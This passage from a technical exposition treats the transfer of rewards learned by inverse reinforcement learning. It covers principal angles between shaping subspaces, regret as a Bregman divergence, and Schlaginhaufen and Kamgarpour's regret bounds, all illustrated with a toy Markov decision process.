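The same formula applies to the target with x = 0.9, because the target's shaping changes include (1 − x, 1, 0, 0) = (0.1, 1, 0, 0). The sine of the second principal angle between the target and the first source is 0.757. The distance between the two rewards modulo the target's shaping subspace is twice that, the 1.51 given earlier. With the paper's misprinted target law, the distance would be 0.80 and the regret about 0.11.

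### Different laws with the same shaping subspace

At β = 0 the formula gives an angle of zero, as it should, because the 75% and 25% laws share a shaping subspace. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proof of this also works for larger problems. Suppose that P′ differs from P by the same shift Δ in the next-state probabilities for every state and action. For any potential v, the expected next value then changes by the same number, ⟨Δ, v⟩, everywhere. We can cancel this constant by adjusting v:

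(E − γP′)v = (E − γP)(v − γ⟨Δ, v⟩/(1 − γ)),

where the fraction is subtracted from every entry of v. The two operators therefore have the same image. A second source adds information about the reward only if it changes how the next state depends on the current state and action. Making one state more likely by the same amount everywhere doesn't count, however large the amount.

The reverse cannot happen, because laws that are close together always have small angles. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that

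sin θ_max(P, P′) ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)) √(|S|/|A|) ‖P − P′‖,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, the most by which a matrix can stretch a unit vector. The proof starts from the fact that sin θ_max is the norm of the difference between the projections onto the two subspaces. A standard perturbation theorem limits this difference to γ‖P − P′‖ divided by the smallest singular value of E − γP. That singular value is at least (1 − γ)√(|A|/|S|), which gives the bound.

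In the toy problem, the factor in front of ‖P − P′‖ is 9. For the two sources at β = 0.01, ‖P⁰ − P¹‖ is about 1.4, so the bound is about 13, which is useless because a sine can't exceed 1. We can tighten it by replacing P⁰ with the law in which state 0 always comes up 25% of the time, which has the same shaping subspace as P⁰. That law's distance from P¹ is √2 β, or 0.014, so the bound becomes 0.13. The true sine, 0.0064, is still 20 times smaller. A factor of 10 in this gap comes from 1/(1 − γ), which does not appear in the exact formula.

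The bound is more natural for environments that are mixtures. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's windy grid, each move follows the ordinary rules with probability 1 − β, and with probability β, the wind strength, the agent is also pushed one cell further. One expert faces a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The difference between their transition laws is β times the difference at β = 1, so all the angles must shrink to zero as β does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour computed the second angle for values of β from 0.01 to 1 and found that it increased with β.

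### When the dynamics are estimated

So far we have assumed that the transition laws are known. If we have only estimates P̂⁰ and P̂¹, the angles have errors too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for every i,

|sin θᵢ(P⁰, P¹) − sin θᵢ(P̂⁰, P̂¹)| ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)) √(|S|/|A|) (‖P⁰ − P̂⁰‖ + ‖P¹ − P̂¹‖).

The error in the sine is therefore at most proportional to the error in the dynamics. In the toy problem with β = 0.75, this bound guarantees a positive second angle if the two estimation errors add up to clearly less than 0.065. At β = 0.01, their sum would have to be less than 0.0007.

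Rolland and colleagues had already warned that the rank of an estimated matrix can mislead, because tiny perturbations change it. Random errors in the estimates will usually make two sources pass the rank condition even if the true laws fail it. They proposed a threshold instead. Let ε be a limit on the spectral-norm error in each action's transition matrix, and let s₂ be the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix [E − γP̂⁰, E − γP̂¹]. (They call it an eigenvalue, but the matrix is generally not square.) The true laws satisfy the rank condition if

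s₂ > εγ√(2|A|).

This works because estimation errors can move each singular value by at most the right-hand side, so if the estimated s₂ is larger than that, its true value cannot be zero. In the toy problem at β = 0.01, s₂ is about 0.0014, and the test succeeds only if ε is below about 0.0008. Rolland and colleagues also show that ε falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of sampled transitions, so certifying an angle half as large takes roughly four times as many samples.

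The threshold accounts only for errors in the dynamics. With a perfect simulator, ε is zero and the toy sources pass at any positive β, but the reversed reward still fits 10,000 of the second expert's choices almost as well as the true reward does. The harm this can do in a target depends on the angle and on how strongly a reward error changes the optimal policy.

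## How does an error in the reward turn into regret?

In the toy problem, the reversed reward fits both source experts almost perfectly but still has a regret of 0.481 in the target. To bound regret in general, we need to show that a small fitting error in a source implies a small error in the reward, and that a small error in the reward implies small regret in a target. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove both with one two-sided inequality, which they derive by writing regret as a Bregman divergence.

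### Regret as a Bregman divergence

Take a convex function h̄, draw its tangent at a point μ′, and follow the tangent to another point μ. The function lies on or above the tangent, and the gap between them at μ is the Bregman divergence:

D(μ, μ′) = h̄(μ) − h̄(μ′) − ⟨∇h̄(μ′), μ − μ′⟩.

If h̄ is half the squared length of a vector, the gap is half the squared distance between μ and μ′. For most other choices of h̄, swapping μ and μ′ changes the gap.

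Now let h̄ be the regularizer, let μ* = RL_P(r) be the optimal occupancy measure for a reward r, and let μ be any other occupancy measure that is possible under P. If the regularizer is steep and every state has positive weight under every policy, then

SubOpt_P(r, μ) = D(μ, μ*).

To prove this, we start from the definition of suboptimality:

SubOpt_P(r, μ) = ⟨r, μ* − μ⟩ − h̄(μ*) + h̄(μ).

Replacing r with ∇h̄(μ*) would turn the right-hand side into the divergence. As we saw earlier, when the regularizer is steep, r and ∇h̄(μ*) differ only by an element of the shaping subspace U_P. The occupancy measures μ* and μ satisfy the same flow constraints, so μ* − μ is perpendicular to U_P. The replacement therefore leaves the inner product unchanged, and the right-hand side equals the divergence.

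Without steepness the identity can fail. The earlier expert has one state, two actions with rewards 0 and 2, and half the squared length of the probability vector as its regularizer. Its optimal policy always takes the better action. A policy that always takes the worse one has a regret of 2, but the divergence between the two policies is only 1. If we raise the better reward from 2 to 100, the regret rises to 100 and the divergence is still 1, because neither policy has changed. *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value* (O'Donoghue, 2022) proves that the divergence never exceeds the regret, and that the two are equal if the optimal policy gives every action a positive probability.

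O'Donoghue works state by state. The divergence between two occupancy measures is an average of divergences between action probabilities, with weights equal to the time that the evaluated policy π spends in each state. With Shannon entropy, the divergence in each state is τ times a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so

SubOpt_P(r, μ) = τ Σₛ ν(s) KL( π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) ),

where ν(s) is the weight of state s under π, and π* is the optimal policy.

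We can check this in the toy target. In state 1, both actions have the same effect and reward, so every policy we compare picks between them at random and the KL divergence is zero. In state 0, the policy trained on the reversed reward crosses with probability 4% and the best policy with probability 79%, which gives a KL divergence of 1.32. The reversed-reward policy spends 36.4% of its discounted time in state 0, so its regret is 0.364 × 1.32 = 0.481. The cloned policy crosses with probability 50%, so its KL divergence in state 0 is only 0.20. It also spends only 9% of its discounted time there, so its regret is much smaller, at 0.018.

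*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses a version of the identity for whole trajectories to study how many samples an agent needs. If a trajectory ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, and we sum over steps instead of averaging, regret is τ times the KL divergence between the trajectories of the evaluated policy and the optimal policy. A KL divergence is an average log-likelihood ratio, so it measures how much evidence one trajectory provides about which policy produced it. In the second toy source at β = 0.01, the fitting error of 0.000011 amounts to 0.00011 per trajectory, so we would need about 9,000 trajectories for the evidence to favor the true reward over the reversed one by a typical factor of 2.7.

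Fitting error and transfer regret use the KL divergence in opposite directions. The fitting error averages KL(expert ‖ learned policy) over the states the expert visits in the source, while the transfer regret averages KL(learned policy ‖ best policy) over the states the learned policy visits in the target. A learned policy can therefore accumulate large regret in states an expert would rarely visit.

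### From policies to rewards: convex conjugates

So far we have compared policies, but the angles between environments concern rewards. The convex conjugate lets us switch from one to the other.

Suppose that a firm can make x units of something at cost f(x) and sell each unit at price y. Its best possible profit is

f*(y) = max over x of [yx − f(x)].

The function f* is the convex conjugate of f. For example, if f(x) = ηx²/2, the firm makes y/η units and earns f*(y) = y²/(2η). The slope of f* is y/η, the number of units the firm makes. The slope equals the output in general, because a small rise in the price increases the revenue from each unit by the same amount, and adjusting the output adds only a second-order gain. The example also shows that a strongly curved cost function has a weakly curved conjugate, since their second derivatives are η and 1/η.

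In a regularized Markov decision process, the reward r plays the part of the price and the occupancy measure μ the part of the output. The cost is h̄(μ) if μ is possible under P, and infinite otherwise. The conjugate is then

f*(r) = max over μ of [⟨r, μ⟩ − h̄(μ)],

which is the optimal regularized value under r. Its gradient is the optimal occupancy measure, ∇f*(r) = RL_P(r).

Shaping adds the same number to the value of every policy, so f* is linear in the shaping directions and its gradient is constant along them. With a steep regularizer, any other change to the reward changes the gradient. Reward classes r + U_P therefore correspond one-to-one with occupancy measures that have no zero entries. Solving the reinforcement learning problem for any reward in a class gives the class's occupancy measure μ, and ∇h̄(μ) + U_P recovers the class.

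We can now write transfer regret in terms of rewards alone. Let μ̂ = RL_P(r̂) be the occupancy measure of the policy trained on the learned reward. Its score under the true reward is

J(r^E, μ̂) = f*(r̂) + ⟨μ̂, r^E − r̂⟩.

This is the tangent to f* at r̂, followed as far as r^E. The best possible score is f*(r^E), so

SubOpt_P(r^E, μ̂) = f*(r^E) − f*(r̂) − ⟨∇f*(r̂), r^E − r̂⟩.

The right-hand side is again a Bregman divergence, this time generated by f* and taken between the two rewards. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) also writes the optimality gap this way. In the firm example, r̂ is a mistaken price. The firm chooses its output for that price but sells at the true one, and the divergence is the profit it loses by not choosing the best output for the true price.

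### The two-sided bound

Let d be the quotient distance between r^E and r̂ modulo U_P, which is the length of the part of r^E − r̂ perpendicular to U_P. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that for any two rewards in a bounded class,

(σ/2) d² ≤ SubOpt_P(r^E, RL_P(r̂)) ≤ d²/(2η).

Here η measures the least curvature of the regularizer, and σ is a positive number that depends on the reward class as well. Since d is the same in both directions, the inequality also holds with r^E and r̂ exchanged. In a source with law P⁰, the exchanged version bounds the expert's suboptimality under r̂, which is the fitting error. If that error is at most ε̂, the left side gives

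d² ≤ 2ε̂/σ,

with d measured modulo U_P⁰. A good fit in the source therefore guarantees a small reward error, apart from shaping. In the target, the right side guarantees that a small reward error causes little regret.

The two steps measure the reward error modulo different subspaces. In the toy problem at β = 0.01, the reversed reward is close to the true one in both sources but far from it in the target. The inequality bounds the regret in each environment separately, so we need the principal angles to bound the target distance using the source distances.

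**The upper side** follows from strong convexity, which means that h̄ rises above each of its tangents by at least η/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. Let μ* be the best occupancy measure for r^E, and let x be its distance from μ̂. The regret is what we would gain under r^E by switching from μ̂ to μ*. We can split this gain into the change in score under r̂ and the inner product ⟨r^E − r̂, μ* − μ̂⟩. The change under r̂ is a loss of at least ηx²/2, because μ̂ is optimal for r̂. The inner product is at most dx, because μ* − μ̂ is perpendicular to U_P and only the part of r^E − r̂ with length d contributes. So

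regret ≤ dx − ηx²/2 ≤ d²/(2η).

The last step holds for every x because the middle expression is largest at x = d/η. Strong convexity limits how far an error in the reward can move the policy, and this also limits the regret.

This proof requires every state to have some minimum weight under every policy, but it doesn't require steepness or a bounded reward class. The regularizer in a rarely visited state has little influence on h̄, so h̄ can be almost flat there even if the entropy term is strongly curved. This makes η smaller for environments with rarely visited states.

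**The lower side** uses the fact that the regret is at least as large as the gain from any particular improvement of μ̂. Let g be the part of r^E − r̂ perpendicular to U_P, and move from μ̂ to μ̂ + αg for a small number α. The move respects the flow constraints. It gains αd² from the difference between the rewards. Under r̂, the score has zero slope at μ̂, because steepness keeps μ̂ away from the boundary. The move therefore costs at most Lα²d²/2 under r̂, where L limits how fast the gradient of h̄ changes in the region around μ̂. Together,

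regret ≥ (α − Lα²/2) d²,

which has the required form with σ = 2α − Lα². If the region is large enough to allow α = 1/L, then σ = 1/L.

The reward class has to be bounded because L must be finite. The gradient of a steep regularizer grows without limit near the boundary of the set of occupancy measures, so no single L works for the whole set. When rewards are bounded, every optimal policy gives each action at least some minimum probability, and a finite L works for the occupancy measures of these policies. A larger reward class allows policies that are closer to deterministic, which makes L larger and σ smaller.

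An example with one state and two actions shows that a better proof could not remove this restriction. Suppose the regularizer is Shannon entropy with τ = 1. If the true reward favors the better action by 10 and the learned reward favors neither action, the regret is 4.3. If the true reward favors the better action by 20 and the learned reward favors it by 10, the reward error is the same (d = 7.1), but the regret is only 0.0004. Both rewards make the agent take the better action more than 99.99% of the time, so the difference between them hardly affects its behavior. If both rewards favored the better action even more strongly, the same error could cause arbitrarily little regret, so no positive σ would work for all such rewards.

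### Small errors, large errors and local curvature

Regret is zero when r̂ = r^E and can't be negative, so as a smooth function of r̂ it has zero slope there, and its leading term in the reward error is quadratic. A small reward error of size d moves the policy by an amount proportional to d, and near the best policy the regret is proportional to the square of the distance moved. Halving a small reward error therefore divides the regret by about four.

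For large errors the growth is slower. If the true reward favors one of two actions by y, and the learned reward doesn't favor either, the regret in the one-state problem is

τ log cosh(y/(2τ)).

This is close to y²/(8τ) if y is well below τ, and close to y/2 − τ log 2 if y is well above it. At τ = 1, raising y from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the regret, from 0.00125 to 0.0050. Raising y from 10 to 20 only increases the regret from 4.3 to 9.3, because an agent that picks between two actions at random can lose at most half of the gap. Liu also finds that the loss changes from linear to quadratic once the error in q* falls below the temperature, when the errors come from estimated transition probabilities instead of an estimated reward.

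In the toy problem's second source, the distance between the true and the reversed reward is about 1.28β for small β. The quadratic bound therefore implies that the fitting error falls with β², as observed earlier.

Quadratic growth is also a poor guide to large errors in the toy target, but here because it underestimates the regret. Changing the learned reward from 0.9 r^E to 0.8 r^E doubles the error and raises the regret about fourfold, from 0.00007 to 0.00031, as quadratic growth predicts. The reversed reward has 20 times the error of 0.9 r^E, so quadratic growth would give a regret of 400 × 0.00007 = 0.028. The actual regret is 0.481, which is 17 times higher.

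An exact formula that Villin and colleagues use accounts for the difference. With u = r^E − r̂, it reads

SubOpt_P(r^E, RL_P(r̂)) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) ⟨u, H(r̂ + tu) u⟩ dt,

where H(r) is the Hessian of f* at r, the matrix of its second derivatives. The Hessian measures how strongly the optimal policy responds to a change in the reward. It is zero in the shaping directions, and also for reward changes in states that the agent can never reach. The integral averages the curvature of f* along the line from r̂ to r^E, with more weight near r̂. In the toy target, the curvature along this line is nearly 50 times higher at the reversed reward than at the true one. The best agent leaves state 0 almost at once, so a slightly different reward affects few of its later choices. An agent trained on the reversed reward lingers there, and a small change in its crossing probability adds up over many steps.

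The constants η and σ have to cover the highest and lowest curvature anywhere in the reward class, so the two sides of the bound can be far apart. If r̂ is close to r^E, the Hessian at r^E measures the reward error more accurately. Villin and colleagues use this Hessian to compare environments, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) use the curvature in the source to bound the estimation error without assuming a minimum weight for every state.

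### The bound that holds for any regularizer

A weaker upper bound needs no strong convexity and holds even without a regularizer:

SubOpt_P(r^E, RL_P(r̂)) ≤ 2d.

To prove it, we can shape r̂ to minimize δ, its largest difference from r^E in any entry, because shaping does not change which policy is optimal. The entries of an occupancy measure sum to one, so replacing the shaped reward with r^E changes any policy's score by at most δ. Under the shaped reward, the learned policy scores at least as high as the policy that is best under r^E, so under r^E it scores at most 2δ lower. Since δ ≤ d, the regret is at most 2d.

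An unregularized agent's regret can reach the limit of 2δ. If one action's true reward is higher than the other's by y, but its learned reward is slightly lower, the agent always takes the wrong action and loses y. Once the learned reward is shifted by the constant that brings it closest to the true reward, the two differ by just over y/2 for each action, so 2δ is just over y. An entropy term would prevent this sudden switch between actions, because the agent would take both about equally often when their learned rewards are nearly equal.

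Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the linear bound, 2d, to limit the reversed reward's fitting error in the second toy source. At β = 0.01, this bound is 0.026, more than 2,000 times the actual error of 0.000011. However, the linear bound is tighter than the quadratic bound, d²/(2η), when the reward error d is greater than 4η. With Shannon entropy, the guaranteed value of η shrinks in proportion to the temperature.

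So even without a steep regularizer, a small reward error in the target still means small regret. But we lose the lower bound, so we can no longer infer from a good fit in the source that the reward error is small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give the extreme case of no regularizer, where the zero reward fits every expert. The zero reward can be as far from the true reward as the reward class allows, and adding more sources doesn't help, however large the angles between them.

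Strong convexity alone does not restore the lower bound. If the regularizer is half the squared length of the vector of action probabilities, a learned reward that favors an action by 1 perfectly fits an expert whose true reward favors it by 100. But if the other action leads to a later reward of 10 under the target dynamics, an agent trained on the learned reward would take that action, losing 100 in true reward to gain 10.

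## How much regret do the bounds allow after learning from two environments, or from one?

A good fit to an expert limits the reward error modulo the source's shaping subspace, but the regret depends on the error modulo the target's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour connect these errors in two theorems, one for a reward learned from two sources and used in any target, and one for a reward learned from one source and used in a target with similar dynamics. Both theorems require a steep, strongly convex regularizer, a bounded reward class and a minimum weight for every state under every policy.

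The target must also have a minimum weight, and "any target" includes transition laws that let the agent avoid some state forever. A nonzero chance of starting in each state is enough to guarantee this minimum, because the weight of state s is then at least (1 − γ)ν₀(s). In the toy problem, this minimum is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

### Two sources, any target

Suppose that the fitting error of r̂ is at most ε̂ in each of two sources, and that the second principal angle θ₂ between the sources is positive. Theorem 3.10 of the paper then bounds the transfer regret in every target by

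ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)].

The proof starts from the two-sided inequality between regret and reward error. Its lower side shows that r̂ is within ē = √(2ε̂/σ) of r^E modulo each source's shaping subspace. A geometric lemma (Lemma F.1 in the paper) then shows that r̂ is within ē/sin(θ₂/2) of r^E modulo the constants. Every target's shaping subspace contains the constants, so the distance modulo that subspace can't be larger. The upper side of the inequality gives a regret of at most

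[ē/sin(θ₂/2)]² / (2η),

which equals ε.

The lemma is easiest to see in a plane, where each source corresponds to a line through r^E and the two lines cross at an angle θ. The rewards within ē of one line form a strip of width 2ē, and those within ē of both lines form a rhombus centered on r^E. Its farthest corners lie on the line that bisects θ. A point on this bisector at distance ℓ from r^E is ℓ sin(θ/2) from each line, so the corners are at ℓ = ē/sin(θ/2). As θ shrinks toward zero, the rhombus gets longer without limit, although both strips keep the same width.

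Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the general case by maximizing over all the ways to split the reward error into components. A shorter proof uses the triangle inequality for angles, which Güntürk and Thao (2019) use to prove a similar result in *Unrestricted iterations of relaxed projections in Hilbert space*. Let x be the part of r^E − r̂ perpendicular to the constants, and let ℓ be its length. Let φ₀ and φ₁ be the angles between x and its projections onto the two shaping subspaces. The distances from x to the subspaces are then ℓ sin φ₀ and ℓ sin φ₁, and both are at most ē.

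Both projections are perpendicular to the constants, so the angle between them is at least θ₂, the smallest angle that such vectors can form. The angle between the projections can't exceed the sum of their angles to x. Therefore φ₀ + φ₁ ≥ θ₂, and at least one of φ₀ and φ₁ is θ₂/2 or more. For that source, ē ≥ ℓ sin(θ₂/2), which is the lemma. (If one of the projections is zero, x is perpendicular to that subspace and ℓ is at most ē.)

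The inequality that Güntürk and Thao prove is

ℓ sin θ₂ ≤ d₀ + d₁,

where d₀ and d₁ are the distances from x to the two subspaces. If both distances equal ē, this is weaker than the lemma by a factor of at most √2. But it is stronger if r̂ fits one source much better than the other, because the lemma uses only the worse fit. For the reversed reward in the toy problem, d₀ is 0 and d₁ is 2 sin θ₂, so the inequality gives ℓ ≤ 2, which is the true distance. For small angles, the lemma gives a limit of almost 4. Since regret bounds grow with the square of the distance, the difference amounts to a factor of four.

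### What a small angle costs

The theorem multiplies the fitting error by 1/(ησ) and by an angle factor, 1/sin²(θ₂/2). The angle factor is at least 2, and it equals 2 when the sources are at 90° to each other. The factor 1/(ησ) is at least 1, because otherwise the lower bound in the two-sided inequality would exceed the upper bound.

For the toy problem's two sources, we can compare the angle factor with the last column below, which divides the reversed reward's transfer regret, 0.481, by its fitting error in the second source.

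| β | θ₂ | Angle factor, 1/sin²(θ₂/2) | Regret ÷ fitting error, reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37° | 98,000 | 43,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.8° | 900 | 380 |
| 0.75 | 36° | 10.6 | 2.7 |

The two columns decrease together, and the actual ratio is between a quarter and a half of the angle factor. So the theorem has roughly the right dependence on the angle, and a better proof could not replace 1/sin²(θ₂/2) with something that grows much more slowly as the sources become more similar. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether the bound as a whole is tight. In this example, most of the looseness comes from 1/(ησ).

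Even if 1/(ησ) were 1, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would require a fitting error of about 0.000001 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.75, a fitting error of 0.009 would be enough.

If the two sources' shaping subspaces share more than the constants, θ₂ is zero and the theorem gives no bound, but the same proof can still give one for some targets. Let m be the dimension of their intersection. *The Fun is Finite* (2020) notes that the first nonzero principal angle, θₘ₊₁, is the smallest angle between the parts of the subspaces that are perpendicular to the intersection. Replacing the constants with the intersection throughout the proof shows that r̂ is within ē/sin(θₘ₊₁/2) of r^E modulo the intersection.

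This limits the regret in every target whose shaping subspace contains the intersection. Rolland and colleagues gave the same condition for exact transfer to a single target. In their investment model, where the first 248 angles are zero, the 249th replaces θ₂. The resulting bound applies to the target with much larger productivity shocks.

### Why the best pair can be a poor guide

With more than two sources, one can apply the theorem to the pair with the largest θ₂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention this extension and warn that the resulting bound may be loose. In some cases the extension gives no bound, even though the sources together determine the reward.

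Suppose there are three states and three environments, both numbered 1 to 3. Action 0 always leads to a uniformly random state. In environment k, action 1 leads to a uniformly random state half of the time and to state k the other half. Adding 1 to the reward in state 3 and subtracting γ times the probability that the next state is 3 is potential shaping, with a potential of 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere. In environments 1 and 2, the probability of moving to state 3 is 1/3 for action 0 and 1/6 for action 1, so the shaping changes the reward in the same way in both, and neither expert's behavior can reveal the change. Since the change is not constant, θ₂ is zero for this pair and, by symmetry, for the other two pairs.

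The expert in environment 3 does reveal the change, because action 1 leads to state 3 with probability 2/3 there. Together, the three experts determine the reward up to a constant. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring constants, the rewards that fit each expert form a plane through r^E in a shared three-dimensional space. The three planes are arranged like the sides of a shallow three-sided pyramid, each tilted by about 18°. Any two sides share an edge, but all three meet only at the top, r^E.

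Rolland and colleagues' joint test detects such cases. For three experts, it checks whether a larger matrix built from all three laws has rank 3|S| − 1. Like the two-expert test, it gives only a yes-or-no result.

For a measure of degree, we can borrow from research on alternating projections, a method that finds a point common to several subspaces by projecting onto each of them in turn. Badea, Grivaux and Müller (2010), in *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections*, recall an earlier example which shows that, with three or more subspaces, the angles between pairs do not determine the method's error. They study several joint measures instead. One of them is

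κ = ‖(Π₁ + … + Π_K)/K − Π‖,

where Π₁ to Π_K are the projections onto the K subspaces, Π is the projection onto their intersection, and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm.

This number also gives a regret bound. For a vector of length ℓ perpendicular to the intersection, the average squared distance to the K subspaces is at least (1 − κ)ℓ². If the sources share only the constants and the reward error is within ē of every source's shaping subspace, then ℓ² ≤ ē²/(1 − κ). The rest of the earlier proof gives a regret of at most

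ε̂ / [ησ(1 − κ)].

For two sources, 1 − κ equals sin²(θ₂/2), so this result reduces to the original theorem. For the three environments above, 1/(1 − κ) is about 22, whereas the angle factor is infinite for every pair.

### One source, nearby target

A single expert leaves the whole shaping subspace U_P⁰ undetermined, so no bound on the fitting error alone can guarantee transfer to other dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore also use the diameter D of the reward class, the largest distance between any two of its rewards. Their Theorem 3.11 bounds the regret in a target with law P by

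ε_P = (2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max },

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the source and the target.

To prove it, we split the reward error r^E − r̂ into a part p that lies in U_P⁰ and a part q perpendicular to U_P⁰. The source expert can reveal only q, and the fitting error limits its length to √(2ε̂/σ). The length of p can be anything up to D. But p lies in the source's shaping subspace, so its distance from the target's is at most sin θ_max times its length. The distance from p + q to U_P is at most the sum of the separate distances, which gives

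d ≤ D sin θ_max + √(2ε̂/σ),

where d is the distance between r̂ and r^E modulo U_P. This is the paper's Proposition D.11 applied to the reward error. (The paper obtains it from the difference between the two projections.) The regret is at most d²/(2η). A sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger one, so d² is at most four times the larger square, and the theorem follows.

More demonstrations reduce ε̂ and with it the first term in the maximum, but they don't change D² sin²θ_max. Once 2ε̂/σ is below D² sin²θ_max, collecting more source data doesn't lower the bound. Villin and colleagues have a similar term in their bound for dynamics outside the training set.

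This remainder comes from the problem itself, not from the proof. Suppose the reward class contains r^E + p, where p lies in U_P⁰ and points in the direction at the largest angle to U_P. This reward fits the source expert perfectly, so an algorithm given only that expert cannot rule it out. Its distance from r^E modulo U_P is ‖p‖ sin θ_max, so by the lower bound in the two-sided inequality, its regret in the target is at least (σ/2)‖p‖² sin²θ_max.

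Fixing the diameter D also rules out the earlier example in which the reward −K r^E caused a large regret after an arbitrarily small change in the dynamics. K can't grow arbitrarily large, and the regret goes to zero with the square of the angle.

The reward class has to contain r^E, which limits how much we can improve the bound by choosing a smaller class. For their algorithm, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the rewards whose entries' absolute values sum to at most 1. That class has a diameter of 2 for any number of states, but it is too small for the toy problem's r^E, whose entries sum to 2. Dividing the rewards and the temperature by the same number would make r^E fit without changing any policy. It would also divide every regret by that number, so a bound of 0.1 would then correspond to a larger loss in the original units.

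### A worked case

Suppose we want to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 in the toy problem at τ = 1. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the most distant pair differs by 2 in each of the four entries, so D = √(4 × 2²) = 4. The paper's guaranteed value of η for Shannon entropy is 0.0005 here. The term that depends on the angle then has to satisfy

2 × 16 × sin²θ_max / 0.0005 ≤ 0.1,

which means that sin θ_max can be at most 0.00125, an angle of 0.07°. If the fit is perfect, we can skip the last step of the proof and use D² sin²θ_max/(2η) directly, which allows a sine of up to 0.0025.

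In the nearby target from before, action 0 in state 0 keeps the agent there with probability 0.75 + δ. With the first toy source, the sine of the angle is about 0.64δ, so the theorem guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 only if δ is below about 0.002.

The actual regret is far smaller than the bound. The two most distant rewards in the class that fit the source equally well are (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). If the first is the true reward and the second is the learned one, the regret at δ = 0.002 is about 0.000005. It reaches 0.1 only when δ is about 0.24, more than 100 times the value the theorem allows. Most of this gap comes from the very small guaranteed value of η.

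### From similar dynamics to small angles

The theorem is stated in terms of angles, but we often know only that the target's transition probabilities are close to the source's. The inequality given earlier (Proposition 3.9 in the paper) covers this case:

sin θ_max(P, P′) ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)) √(|S|/|A|) ‖P − P′‖.

We can derive the bound on sin θ_max without the perturbation theorem that the paper uses. Any reward change of length 1 in U_P has the form (E − γP)v for some potential v. The same potential gives the change (E − γP′)v in the other environment, and the two changes differ by γ(P′ − P)v, which has length at most γ‖P − P′‖‖v‖. The distance from the original change to U_P′ is therefore at most γ‖P − P′‖‖v‖, and the largest such distance over all unit vectors in U_P is sin θ_max.

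We still need to bound the length of v. Let s be the state where v has its largest absolute value, M. For every action a, the entry v(s) − γ(Pv)(s,a) is at least (1 − γ)M in absolute value, because (Pv)(s,a) is an average of entries whose absolute values are at most M. There are |A| such entries, so the reward change has a length of at least √|A| (1 − γ)M. We assumed this length is 1, so M is at most 1/[(1 − γ)√|A|]. The length of v is at most √|S| M, and substituting the bound on M gives the inequality.

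The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears in the derivation because the potential v may contain a large constant, which hardly affects the reward change since (E − γP) multiplies constants by only 1 − γ. Constants belong to both shaping subspaces, so we can subtract the average from v before measuring its length. In the toy problem at β = 0.01, this lowers the upper bound on the sine from 0.13 to 0.009, while the true value is 0.0064. A long horizon makes the angle much more sensitive to changes in the dynamics only if some non-constant potential barely changes from one step to the next, whatever the agent does.

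In the worked case, the inequality's factor is 9, so it guarantees a sine of 0.00125 only if ‖P − P′‖ is at most 0.00014. This corresponds to a δ of about 0.0001, which is 20 times stricter than the condition on the angle. Computing the angle is therefore better when both transition laws are known.

The converse of the inequality fails because laws that are far apart can share a shaping subspace, as the 75% and 25% laws do in the toy problem. The bound for such a pair has no irreducible term, so large differences in the dynamics don't by themselves mean that transfer will be poor.

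### Large angles between sources, small angles to the target

The two theorems place opposite requirements on a pair of environments because they use the pair for different purposes. A reward change in a source environment's shaping subspace is a problem because it can't be detected from the expert's behavior, but a change in the target environment's shaping subspace is harmless.

With two sources, every non-constant change hidden in one should therefore show up clearly in the other. The change that shows up least determines the bound and corresponds to θ₂, the smallest angle that the constants don't force to be zero. With one source and one target, every change hidden in the source should also be nearly harmless in the target. The most harmful change determines the bound and corresponds to the largest angle.

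Since θ₂ can't exceed θ_max, a pair of environments that works well as two sources works poorly as a source and a target. The toy sources at β = 0.75 have an angle factor of only 10.6, but if we observed the expert in just one of them and used the reward in the other, the hidden part of the error could reach 4 × 0.58 = 2.3 for rewards between −1 and 1. A pair suits neither purpose if θ₂ is near 0° and θ_max is near 90°, because one reward change is then nearly hidden in both environments, and another is hidden in the first but has its full effect in the second.

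We can also combine the two arguments when we have two sources and know which target we care about. The lemma for two sources limits the reward error, modulo constants, to ē/sin(θ₂/2), and this can replace D in the proof for a nearby target. The regret is then at most

(ε̂/(ησ)) · [1 + sin θ_max / sin(θ₂/2)]²,

where θ_max is the largest angle between the target and whichever source is closer to it. Unlike the bound for one source, this goes to zero with the fitting error. It can also be much smaller than the bound for arbitrary targets. Take the toy sources at β = 0.01, and a target that differs from the second source only in that β is 0.02. The angle between the target and the second source is about the same as the angle between the two sources, so the squared bracket is about 9. For an arbitrary target, the corresponding factor is 98,000.

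## How large are the constants, and what do experiments show?

Besides the angles, the regret bounds depend on η and σ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out guaranteed values of both constants for two regularizers. For Shannon entropy,

η = τ ν_min / H_γ²,

σ = ν_min exp(−2R H_γ/τ) / (2D |S| |A|^(2 + H_γ)).

Here H_γ = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter, and ν_min is the minimum weight of any state under any policy. R is the largest absolute value of any reward entry in the class, and D is the diameter of the class. The formulas apply when τ is less than D.

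The other regularizer is the Tsallis-1/2 entropy, which is more common in research on bandits (repeated choices without a changing state). It sets h = −2τ(Σₐ √π(a|s) − 1) and gives

η = τ ν_min / (2|A| H_γ²),

σ = ν_min / (2√2 D |S| |A| [(2R/τ + 3√|A|) H_γ]³).

### Where the factors come from

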